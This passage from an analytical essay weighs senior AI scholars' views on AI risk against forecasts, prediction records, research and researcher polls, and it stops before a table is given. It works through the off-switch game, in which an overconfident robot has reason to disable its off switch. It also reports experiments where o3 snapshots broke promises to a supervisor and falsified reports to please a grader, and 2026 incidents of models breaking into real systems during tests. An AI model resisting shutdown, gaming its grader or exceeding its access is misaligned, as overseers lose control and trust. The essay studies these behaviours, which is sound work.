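Superforecasters seem to learn from such surprises. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares some answers from the eighth round, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, with those of nine months earlier. On a ten-point scale of how much AI will have changed society by 2040, superforecasters had raised their average by 0.39 points and experts by 0.20. Both groups now gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. Although superforecasters had been slower than experts to believe in AI progress in 2022, they now expected this agreement slightly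 sooner. If it happens, the median superforecaster expected it in 2047, three years before the median expert.

Even these revised forecasts looked cautious within weeks. METR measures how long a software task can be, in hours of skilled human work, before a model's success rate drops below 80%. The record was 1.5 hours when the round opened, and the median forecasts for the end of 2026 were about 3.4 hours from experts and 3.5 from superforecasters. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

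The ninth round, in May and June, asked about catastrophe, again defined as more than 10% of people dying within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert puts the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly until 2030, and at 10% if it progresses rapidly. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. These figures are a useful addition to a single risk estimate because readers can adjust for which scenario looks closer.

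In the scenarios LEAP used in 2025, even "slow progress" included AI that could handle about half of all eight-hour freelance programming jobs by the end of 2030, as well as household robots that could make coffee and unload a dishwasher. One critic thought this extremely aggressive for the slowest option and objected that respondents could not choose anything slower. One of the report's authors replied that panellists only had to pick the scenario that matched best, so "slow" also covered any slower progress, and added that some respondents thought the slow scenario had already happened.

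A second criticism led to a correction. LEAP had asked panellists what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario at the end of 2030, and the institute had reported the average answer for rapid progress as a 23% chance. But an expected share of the vote is not a probability. A candidate expected to win 55% of the vote, for example, may be almost certain to win. The institute changed its report to say that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario. This was a basic mistake for specialists in probability, although they had published enough detail for outsiders to find it.

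### Programs with a good record

By mid-2026 some AI systems, like superforecasters, had an impressive forecasting record. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark. The comparison was indirect, since the institute had last collected the humans' forecasts in 2024. In a more recent contest, which Wilson (2026) describes in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, ten professional forecasters beat the ten best bots, but not by a statistically significant margin.

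Robert de Neufville (2026), a forecaster who now works with an AI forecasting company, misjudged AI progress in his own line of work. He admits in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that a year earlier he hadn't thought AI was close to human performance.

Few people would be comfortable deferring to forecasting programs on extinction just because the programs have a good record on short-term questions. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) writes that nobody yet knows how the programs' success declines on less traditional questions, such as what would follow *if* a certain party won an election. The same doubt applies to human forecasters with good short-term records.

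### What AI scholars have predicted

Senior AI scholars have no comparable record of scored forecasts, but some have made dated predictions. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI, wrote that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the reigning champion, in 1997. In 1965 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be capable of doing any work a man can do. Marvin Minsky, another founder, wrote in 1967 that within a generation the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved. Life magazine quoted him in 1970 as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, though he later disputed the quotation.

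Nobody at the time had better credentials than Simon and Minsky, and few people had thought about AI more broadly. Their mistakes, including Simon's underestimate of how long computer chess would take, are a good reason to distrust a senior scholar who promises a breakthrough by a certain date. But they don't show that such scholars always expect too much. In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who later supervised Melanie Mitchell's doctorate, speculated that a program able to beat anyone at chess would need general intelligence and would do more than play chess. Deep Blue could only play chess, so Hofstadter had overestimated what the task required.

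In *How We're Predicting AI — or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive and found that more than a third, whenever they were made, put it 15 to 25 years away. They also reported that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts, which would seriously weaken any claim to authority on the subject.

That second finding was wrong. In 2016 Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, traced it to a misread spreadsheet column, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The column recorded how people arrived at their predictions, but Armstrong and Sotala had taken it to record whether those people were experts. When AI Impacts sorted the people by occupation, researchers working on general intelligence expected it sooner than other AI researchers did. The groups' predictions therefore did differ, but this doesn't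 show that any group was more accurate.

Living generalists have made few checkable predictions. Russell said in 2015 that superintelligent AI would probably arrive within his children's lifetime. In *Human Compatible* (2019) he estimated about eighty years, which he called more conservative than the typical researcher's timeline. Most of that period is still to come. In the same book he listed language and common sense among the areas where AI still needed conceptual breakthroughs. Progress in language, at least, came much sooner than that suggested, largely from training bigger networks on more text.

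Wooldridge made a more testable claim in *The Road to Conscious Machines* (2020), where he ranked tasks for computers by difficulty and put understanding a story and answering questions about it among those that were nowhere near solved. Within three years, publicly available chatbots were doing this. He gave no date, so strictly speaking he made no false prediction, but like Norvig he had not seen how close the field was to solving this task.

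Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who once ran MIT's AI laboratory, has probably tracked his predictions better than anyone else of this generation. On 1 January 2018 he published a list of dated predictions, and he has reviewed them every New Year since. He predicted, for example, that no laboratory would have a program before 2023 that could follow a long conversation without falling into repetitive patterns. Brooks is well known for his scepticism about AI hype, but ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so this prediction was off by a few months at most.

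Heads of AI companies have tended to err in the other direction. In December 2024, Elon Musk said it was increasingly likely that AI would exceed the intelligence of any single human by the end of 2025. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts this as a miss, along with predictions by Sam Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Hinton's 2016 warning that hospitals should stop training radiologists. The only success among its five settled predictions is the Olympiad gold medal, which superforecasters had thought very unlikely. The site is unsigned and picks the most publicized predictions, so its list is better evidence about those than about the average engineer's forecasts.

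Hardly any of these predictions concern harm. In March 2026 Wooldridge said that the commercial rush would cause a major AI disaster, but he didn't say by when. LEAP's ninth round included a similar question with a deadline. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Both groups think that if such an event happens, there is an even chance it will be by 2035. Wooldridge may well be right, but it will be hard to know how much credit to give him, because a prediction without a deadline can't be proved wrong.

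## What training in classical AI does and does not tell us about frontier models

Hardly any senior generalists have a record of scored forecasts, so readers have to judge them mainly by what they know. The relevance of that knowledge depends on which part of the risk question they are answering. The question has at least four parts, and different people study each one.

AI risk depends partly on how capable models will become, and the best evidence on this comes from people who run training experiments and measure how the results change with more computing power. It also depends on what goals training gives the models. Studying that requires experiments on trained networks and some theory about what an agent with a given goal would do. What models could do with access to the world is largely a matter of computer security, and of biology or engineering for some kinds of harm. How people and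 governments would respond is a subject for political scientists, economists, lawyers and historians.

A catastrophe of the kind Russell fears needs all four parts to go badly, so the probabilities multiply. Suppose a reader thinks there is an 80% chance that models will become capable enough to overpower people, a 30% chance that such models will have goals that conflict with ours, a 30% chance that they will then get the access they need, and a 30% chance that people will fail to stop them. The chance of catastrophe is then about 2%. If a scholar who knows a lot about goals persuades the reader to raise that figure to 60%, the total doubles to about 4%. If the reader is so impressed that they also accept the scholar's 60% for access and for people failing to stop the models, the total rises to about 17%. Most of the increase then comes from subjects the scholar may know little about.

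### The off-switch game

Classical training is most useful for questions about goals. Some people argued that no machine would resist being switched off unless somebody programmed it to protect itself. Russell replied that a robot can't fetch the coffee if it is dead, an example of instrumental convergence. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016), which Russell wrote with colleagues at Berkeley, turned this dispute into a calculation of when a machine would let a person switch it off.

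A robot is considering an action that may be good or bad for its user. It can act immediately without consulting the user, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or announce the action and wait for the user to allow it or press the off switch. The robot wants whatever is good for the user but isn't sure what that is. The user knows and, for now, never makes a mistake.

Suppose the robot thinks there is a 0.6 probability that the action is worth +10 to the user and a 0.4 probability that it is worth −20. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. If the robot waits, the user will allow the action when it is worth +10 and switch the robot off when it is worth −20, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The robot's next best option is to switch itself off, which is worth 0, so it gains 6 by leaving the decision to the user. Like the paperclip robot that is unsure what its owner wants,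 it waits because the user's decision contains information it needs.

The gain is always the smaller of the expected benefit of the good actions that the user lets through (here 6) and the expected harm of the bad actions that the user blocks (here 8). If the robot is certain that the action is good, there is no expected harm to block, and if it is certain that the action is bad, there is no expected benefit to let through. The gain is zero in both cases because the robot can already predict the user's decision and get the same result without asking.

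A gain of zero would be harmless if users never made mistakes. But suppose the robot is certain that its action is worth +10, and the user wrongly presses the switch one time in ten. Acting at once is worth 10 and waiting is worth only 9, so the robot now has a reason to disable the switch. Here is the same calculation for different levels of confidence, with a user who is equally likely to make either kind of mistake:

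| Chance the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a perfect user | Gain from waiting | User error rate above which waiting no longer pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 6 | 43% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 2 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 0.2 | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0% |

At 60% confidence, the robot should wait for a user who is wrong as often as four times in ten. If the user were wrong more often than that, the robot would switch itself off. At 99% confidence, it should bypass any user who is wrong more than about one time in fifty.

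Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also worked out a more realistic version, in which users mostly make mistakes when little is at stake and the robot's belief about the action's value follows a bell curve. The gain from waiting is then σ²s − |μ|c, where μ is the robot's best estimate of the value and σ² is the variance of its belief. The slope s is how sharply, on average, the user's chance of allowing the action rises as the action gets better, and c is the chance that the user overrules the robot's best guess. Waiting is therefore more attractive when the robot is uncertain about a sensible user's wishes, and less so when it is confident and the user is erratic. Their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible for the car to offer the toddler an off switch, because the car has little doubt about its job and the toddler has poor judgement.

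Other researchers have reached similar conclusions with different versions of the game. According to *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), a robot that is too certain of what an irrational user wants has less reason to let the user switch it off. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) includes a proof that when the user is only partly rational, the robot will not interfere with the switch only if it is uncertain, though uncertainty doesn't guarantee safety.

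Designers can't solve the problem by making a robot as unsure as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that uncertainty beyond what the evidence supports makes the robot less useful, and that the loss is steeper when it has more actions to choose from. They also acknowledge that in their game the robot can learn about the user's wishes only from the user's decision. A robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what the user wants and then decide for itself. This limitation is serious for language models, which are trained on an enormous amount of text about what people want.

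Even so, this is classical AI at its best. It turns a vague worry into exact conditions, and a reader can check the argument without knowing anything about neural networks.

### Goals that nobody wrote down

The off-switch game assumes a robot whose goal is already to do what is good for its user, but nobody can write that goal into a trained network. In reinforcement learning, an automatic grader scores a model's attempts at a task, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. A model might score well because it pursues what users want, or because it has learned to work out what the grader will reward. Both lead to the same behaviour as long as the grader rewards what users want.

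*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to test whether a model does what it believes its grader prefers. Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented memos, news articles and manuals in which the grader prefers one thing and users or the company's leaders prefer the opposite. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. If each copy then does what the grader prefers in its own documents, the model is following the grader. The documents never showed an AI acting on these preferences, so the model could not imitate one. The researchers also kept the grader's preference out of the prompt, because a capable model may recognise such a statement as a test.

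The first tests of the method used models deliberately trained to please the grader, the users or the company's leaders. The method mostly identified the right party, but was less reliable for the model trained to please users.

They then applied it to four snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model, taken at different stages of one run of reinforcement learning without safety training. Some of the invented preferences were trivial, such as a preference for single or double quotation marks in code. On average across 14 coding evaluations, later snapshots sided more with the grader. The results changed comparatively little across snapshots when the conflict was between users and company leaders, so the model had not just become generally more responsive to authority.

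In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and completing the task. The late snapshot broke its promise 87% of the time when its documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task, but only 9% of the time when they described one that rewarded honesty. The early snapshot's figures were 40% and 24%. A test in which the model could falsify regulatory reports showed a similar pattern.

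The off-switch game helps explain why this matters. Suppose a model maximizes only its score, and predicts with certainty that an action will score +10 whatever the user thinks of it. If the model waits for the user's decision, the user still blocks the action 40% of the time, so waiting is worth 6, as before, but acting at once is now worth 10. The user's decision contains information about what is good for the user, but that no longer helps the model predict its score. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare a switch-off unrelated to the action's value to being struck by lightning, and for this model a switch-off by the user is like that. Classical theory therefore still shows what a reward-seeking model would have reason to do, but only experiments can show whether training produces such a model.

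So far the experiments have had conflicting results. Højmark and colleagues studied one training run of one model family, mostly on short programming tasks. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published snapshots from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Alparslan and colleagues also tested Olmo 3, and its answers showed less power-seeking by the end of training. Olmo 3 presumably had much less reinforcement learning than o3. Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their own recipe many times, so they warn that a negative result on a new model may only mean that the invented documents didn't work properly. Together, the results seem to show that reinforcement learning can make a model seek reward, but not that it usually does.

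Researchers are now trying to explain why it happens in some cases. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with colleagues at OpenAI, Anthropic and the safety group Redwood Research, sets out a formula for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The aim is to replace the qualitative arguments that dominate this debate with measurements. One prediction is that spreading a fixed amount of training over more kinds of task favours strategies that help with nearly all of them, such as working out what the grader rewards, over tricks that help with only one type of puzzle. The same hypothesis appears in *Physics of RL*, a post about a simplified mathematical model in which reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate if training is varied enough.

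*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tests whether the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how traits spread, also applies to small language models. A trait can spread because it goes along with success, even if nobody rewards the trait itself. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a task and mentions the grader in 20 of them. Fifteen of those 20 succeed, as do 40 of the other 80. If training keeps only the successes, the share that mentions the grader rises from 20% to 27% (15 of 55).

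A scholar trained in probability, as Russell and Norvig are, could learn this quickly. But training in logic or planning would not have enabled them to predict what o3 would do. The research supports Russell's testimony that nobody understands how these systems work. OpenAI had to help train copies of o3 on thousands of false documents to find out whose preferences it was optimizing for.

### The bitter lesson

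The best-known criticism of classical methods is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), an essay by Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton argues that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit computing power have beaten the alternatives by a large margin. Researchers tend to work as if their computing power were fixed, in which case adding human knowledge is almost the only way to improve a program. But computing gets cheaper so fast that far more of it becomes available soon after a typical project ends. A general method that can use it then overtakes the program built on human knowledge.

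Applied to AI risk, the criticism is that people who spent decades building knowledge into programs will expect too little from programs without built-in knowledge. They would find no rules of logic inside a language model and conclude that it will never reason well. If Sutton is right, classical training could make people worse at judging capability, because it makes them confident in the wrong conclusion.

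The record only partly supports this. Norvig and Wooldridge did not foresee how well language models would work, but neither did Hinton or the superforecasters, so classical training can't explain all of these mistakes. Sutton recommends two methods, search and learning, and search is a classical method. Deep Blue beat Kasparov largely by searching through huge numbers of chess positions. Sutton criticizes the habit of building in human knowledge, which is only part of the classical tradition.

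Rodney Brooks, the roboticist who grades his own predictions every year, replied a week later in *A Better Lesson*. He pointed out that people had still used their knowledge of the problem to design important parts of the successful networks. Networks that recognise images, for instance, have a structure that helps them identify an object wherever it appears in the picture.

Accepting the bitter lesson doesn't settle how far today's models will go, either. Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* credits Sutton with the seminal textbook on reinforcement learning, and its summary reports his view that language models represent roughly a quarter of intelligence. He wants agents that keep learning from their own experience rather than from people. He co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to build them, so he has a commercial interest in this view. But it would be odd to cite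 his essay "The Bitter Lesson" as proof that bigger language models will be enough when he doesn't think so.

Knowing how a method works is a poor basis for saying what it will never do with a thousand times more computing power. Wooldridge has drawn this kind of inference at least twice, and events in 2026 have tested both.

### Can language models reason?

In the announcement for his February 2026 lecture, the Royal Society says that current systems "manifestly fail many of the most basic tests of rational intelligence" and calls them "comically suggestible".

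Later in the year, AI systems solved some of the hardest open problems in mathematics. Live Science reported in *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (September 2026) that about 10,000 OpenAI agents, working for 88 hours, had proved that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. In December an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major problem in topology, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere*.

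Computers checked both results, the second with the proof-checking language Lean. A proof checker tests each step of an argument and rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow logically, however fluent or confident the writing. An AI system that produces such a proof has made a very long chain of valid inferences, so it is no longer true that systems built on language models can't do rational inference. Wooldridge spoke several months before these proofs, and he may have been right about many of the models he had used. But his lecture would have badly misled anyone who relied on it to predict what such models could soon do.

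Some of Wooldridge's thesis still holds. If all 10,000 agents ran for the full 88 hours, they used 880,000 hours of machine time, or about a century. With a checker, the agents can make any number of mistakes and keep only what is correct. Someone who asks a chatbot about a rash or a tenancy agreement has no checker, and the answer may be as unreliable as Wooldridge says.

The checker is also a good example of what Wooldridge calls "algorithmic intelligence". Classical AI researchers spent decades on programs that handle formal proofs. He is right that this differs from what a language model does alone, but if he meant the difference as a limit, he overlooked what a language model and a checker can do together.

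Unreliable systems aren't necessarily safe, though. A model that is right one time in a hundred is far too unreliable for medicine, but one that breaks into a computer network at that rate could be dangerous because it can keep trying. Unreliability protects people mainly when a failed attempt uses up significant resources or exposes the attacker.

The Royal Society's announcement also says that researchers are inventing "a completely new field of experimental AI" to understand these systems. This seems right, and it suggests that Wooldridge himself does not expect classical theory to predict how the systems behave. The studies of reward-seeking are a good example of the new field.

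### Can people keep AI away from anything lethal?

Wooldridge argued in 2023 that the risk from AI is limited as long as nobody gives it control of anything lethal. This is hard to fault as advice, but it is a reason not to worry only if AI systems control nothing beyond what people give them.

That assumption failed in 2026. Anthropic reported in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) that its models had broken into real outside systems in four incidents during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) reported that Meta had confirmed a similar case, and The Indian Express' *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026)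 reported that Google had too. Nobody had given the models control of these systems, and they got in through their own skill and an unintended connection.

Classical AI, Wooldridge's own tradition, should have prepared people for this, and here it offers a good reply to his argument. A search program will use any available move that leads to its goal, including one the programmer forgot to rule out. The outcome therefore depends on which moves are available, and people may be mistaken about that.

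The incidents are weaker evidence for the kind of takeover Russell fears. The models were hacking because they were being tested on hacking, and Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in the four cases. It judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, which it counted as misaligned behaviour. This is quite close to the accidents Wooldridge expects, and it fits his complaint that current systems can't tell what is true. A company's network is also much less dangerous than a weapon or a power station.

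Wooldridge could restate his argument as a claim that people can reliably keep capable models away from anything lethal. That may be true, but how far away they can be kept is a question for security engineers, and thirty years of work on logic and multi-agent systems is not much help in answering it.

### Where a generalist's judgement is strong, ordinary or weak

The generalists are strong when they reason from a stated goal to its consequences. Russell's claim that an overconfident machine has less reason to accept correction comes with a proof, so readers can give it a lot of weight. The generalists are much weaker when they describe a particular model's goals. Russell is better placed than most of them to do this, because he directs a research centre in this area and probably follows the experiments closely. But that authority comes from knowing the experiments, so a younger researcher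 who knows them equally well deserves the same weight.

Senior generalists can judge trends in AI capability as well as other informed people, and those who talk regularly to frontier practitioners may have enough interactional expertise to do a bit better. Their judgement is weak when they infer from how a model works that it will never be able to do something.

Senior generalist AI scholars are weakest on how an AI system could gain access to the outside world. They can usefully warn that a capable system may find a route nobody thought of, but whether such a route exists in a hospital, a bank or a laboratory depends on details that few AI scholars have studied.

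Their judgement of how people and governments would respond is also ordinary, except that their field studies some of the relevant game theory. Russell describes companies that would each like to slow down but can't do so alone, which is a standard problem in game theory, and multi-agent researchers such as Wooldridge study similar ones. This work helps explain why companies keep racing, but it doesn't show whether a serious accident would lead governments to intervene, or how quickly. Its models also leave a lot out. The off-switch game has a single user who knows what is good and can press the switch without losing anything. With a frontier model, executives or officials would decide, and they might disagree about the danger and stand to lose a great deal of money or influence by acting.

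This division gives some reason to weigh Russell's opinion more heavily than Wooldridge's. Classical training helps most with questions about goals, which are central to Russell's argument, and least with capability and access, which are Wooldridge's main grounds for dismissing extinction. But a catastrophe would also depend on capability, access and the human response, and Russell has no special authority on how likely those are to go wrong.

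## What polls of senior AI researchers show

Russell and Wooldridge disagree about the risk of extinction, and it matters which of them is closer to what most senior researchers think. If nearly all senior researchers dismissed the danger, a reader would need a good reason to side with Russell. Several polls are relevant, but most covered AI researchers in general, and the few that covered senior ones were small or asked about something else.

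### The quarrel of 2016

In 2012 and 2013, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom polled four groups about machines that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person (*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, 2016). One group was the 100 most-cited living AI authors. The ranking covered all years up to May 2013, so most of these authors had probably made their names before deep learning became dominant. This group probably comes closest to the senior generalists of any that pollsters have asked about danger.

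Müller and Bostrom told respondents to assume that such machines will exist at some point. Respondents then divided 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". These are the average answers for the two worst outcomes:

| Group | Replies | On balance bad | Existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 most cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 13% | 8% |
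| Greek AI association | 26 of about 250 | 13% | 6% |
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 17% | 18% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 12% | 24% |
| All four groups | 170 of 549 | 13% | 18% |

The abstract says experts see about a one in three chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome. That figure combines all four groups, and people at the general intelligence conferences gave 72 of the 170 answers. Among the most cited authors, the figure was 21%.

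Seniority probably doesn't explain the lower level of worry, because the Greek researchers, most of whom were presumably much less famous, gave almost the same answers as the senior researchers. More likely, people who travel to a conference on general intelligence already take the subject seriously.

PT-AI's *Questionnaire Experts Comments* reproduces the comments that some respondents signed. Russell wrote that progress was rapid and that it was time for the field "to grow up". Stephen Muggleton, who built his career on combining logic with machine learning, thought sales of books and films were driving most of the fear. Thomas Dietterich, a machine learning researcher, thought the chief danger might be AI that manipulates people. But he expected that several systems with different owners would have to collude for this to happen, and he doubted that it would.

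Bostrom used the poll in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which argues that such AI could be catastrophic. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, objected to this use of it and ran his own poll. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* (2019) reports that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) sent Etzioni's poll in March 2016 to 193 of its Fellows, whom it honours for significant contributions, usually over at least ten years. The poll quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked one question: "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?"

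Eighty Fellows replied. None of them chose "in the next 10 years", six chose 10 to 25 years, 54 chose more than 25 years and 20 chose "never". Etzioni reported this in MIT Technology Review under the headline "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity".

In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Allan Dafoe, then a political scientist at Yale, and Stuart Russell replied that Etzioni's poll had asked about dates, not danger. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years". Etzioni called anything that far away "beyond the foreseeable horizon", and so counted Russell among the experts who saw no threat. Dafoe and Russell pointed out that, by the same reasoning, we should ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change.

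They were right about this, and right that the two polls agree. The median answer from the most cited researchers in Müller and Bostrom's poll was that machines would have an even chance of matching people at most jobs by 2050. These researchers gave only a 50% chance that much more capable machines would follow within 30 years. Most of them would presumably have answered "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's poll too.

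Dafoe and Russell also made the earlier poll sound stronger than it was. They wrote that more than half of the most cited respondents saw at least a 15% chance of a bad or extremely bad effect on humanity. They didn't mention that only 29 people had replied, so "more than half" could mean 15 people. The bad effects also included outcomes much milder than extinction. Dafoe and Russell suggested that Etzioni's headline could equally have been that 75% of experts think superintelligence is inevitable. That goes too far, because a Fellow who thought it would probably, but not certainly, arrive in some later century had no better answer to choose.

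Etzioni was right that very few senior researchers expected superintelligence soon. His poll also provided some evidence about danger, since the 20 Fellows who answered "never" almost certainly did not fear superintelligence. But they were a quarter of the respondents, and he did not ask the other 60 whether they were worried.

In a response dated 2 November 2016, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous Fellow who had likened Bostrom to Donald Trump. He agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work, but maintained that his own article had contributed unique data. He wrote that "time will tell" on their remaining differences. He did not answer the objection about dates or explain his use of Russell's reply.

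Dafoe and Russell also gave a historical warning about experts who say "never". On 11 September 1933 Lord Rutherford, perhaps the most eminent nuclear physicist in the world, called the prospect of extracting energy from atoms "moonshine". Less than 24 hours later, Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. This is a good reason not to treat the 20 Fellows' answer as final. But people remember the story because it is so extreme, and it doesn't show how often eminent scientists are wrong when they rule something out. Elsewhere, the reply lists Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and Marvin Minsky among the luminaries who had pointed to risks from AI, but if Rutherford's eminence didn't make him right, theirs is weak evidence too.

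### The Expert Survey on Progress in AI

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues did ask about danger in a much larger survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025). In October 2023 they wrote to everyone they could reach who had published the year before at one of six leading AI venues. They offered $50 for taking part and said only that the survey was about the future of AI progress. 2,778 people responded, 15% of those they reached.

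Each respondent got one of three questions about extinction, chosen at random, and nearly all of them also answered a more general question about the long-run effects of AI that outperforms people at every task. An earlier version of the paper, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), gives the averages:

| What respondents gave a probability for | Answers | Median | Mean | Share giving at least 10% |
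|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes this | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| AI advances cause this within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| The long-run effect is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 2,704 | 5% | 9.0% | 38% |

The question behind the first result covered permanent disempowerment, in which people survive, as well as extinction, and it had no time limit. News reports often omit both details and shorten the result to "a 5% chance of extinction". The mean is much higher than the median because some respondents gave very high answers. For example, if five people answer 0%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 55%, their median is 5% and their mean is 16.2%.

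The second row shows how much the wording matters. Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause a catastrophe, so its probability can't be higher than the one in the first row. Yet the median answer was twice as high. Nobody saw both questions, so no individual was being inconsistent, but naming a specific cause seems to have made the catastrophe easier to imagine.

Wording had an even larger effect on dates. Some respondents estimated how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance that machines outperform people at every task, and their combined answer was 17 years. Others gave probabilities for fixed numbers of years, and their answers implied 34 years. When the question was about automating every *occupation* instead of every task, the date moved from 2047 to 2116, although the two achievements sound almost the same.

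These effects make it unwise to rely on the exact figures, but a majority of respondents gave an outcome as bad as extinction at least a 5% chance, whichever question they answered. Grace notes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025) that the median was also 5% among respondents who said they had thought little or very little about the subject. A small group of very worried respondents therefore can't have produced this finding.

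Earlier surveys, which Grace and colleagues summarise, mostly found less concern. In 2019, the median machine learning researcher gave "extremely bad" outcomes a 2% chance. In 2022, 36% of language researchers thought it plausible that AI decisions could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. In a 2023 survey of 216 computer science professors, 72% were optimistic about where AI will end up and 17% were pessimistic.

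Researchers can be optimistic about AI and still seriously worried about it. In the 2023 Expert Survey, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. We therefore can't infer from Norvig's optimism whether he would put the chance that high.

Respondents also read a summary of Russell's argument that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". Of those who rated it, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. Respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on this now than on other AI problems. So many researchers take Russell's central argument seriously, even if most don't share his urgency.

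However, 55% thought that people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research. Some of the misunderstanding may be the researchers' own, since Field found that many of them barely knew the basic terms of AI safety.

The results are now three years old. AI Impacts ran another round in 2024, but its FAQ still listed the results as "coming soon" at the end of October 2025. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) still used the 2023 figures for comparison as late as March 2026. In that study, the audience at a Harvard event about AI risk answered a slightly altered version of the first question. Their mean answer was 50.5%, so people who choose to attend such an event are evidently a poor guide to what researchers think.

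Researchers' views may have changed a good deal since 2023. Respondents to that year's survey expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could solve a long-standing problem in mathematics, but AI solved several such problems in 2026. Faster progress may not have made researchers more worried, though. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date by which respondents gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task moved 13 years earlier, yet their mean probability of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%.

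### The 2025 panel survey

AAAI, the association whose Fellows Etzioni had polled, published a report on the future of AI research in March 2025. The report's panel of 24 experienced researchers included Russell, Wooldridge, Etzioni, Brooks and Mackworth, and Norvig contributed to the chapter on artificial general intelligence. AAAI (2025) put the report's survey to its whole community, and about 20% of the 475 respondents were students, so the results do not show what these senior researchers in particular think.

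According to The Decoder, 76% of respondents thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current AI approaches would produce general intelligence. This is even weaker evidence about danger than Etzioni's poll, because a researcher might expect general intelligence to come from another approach and still be very worried about it, as Russell was in *Human Compatible*.

*Teun van der Weij's Shortform* reports that when the survey asked about priorities, 77% of respondents preferred designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits to pursuing general intelligence directly. This doesn't show which risks concerned them, since a person could hold that preference whether they feared extinction or biased hiring software.

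Classical AI still had plenty of support. AAAI reports that 61.8% thought symbolic techniques would have to make up at least half of what human-level reasoning requires. However, only a little over 55% of respondents answered the questions about reasoning, and most of those said the topic was relevant to their own research. "Half" is also hard to interpret. If a language model writes a proof and a symbolic program checks it, there is no agreed way to measure what percentage of the reasoning was symbolic.

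### Differences by seniority

Only the Expert Survey has published a proper breakdown of opinions on danger by seniority. Grace and colleagues give the share of each group that put the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome at 5% or more:

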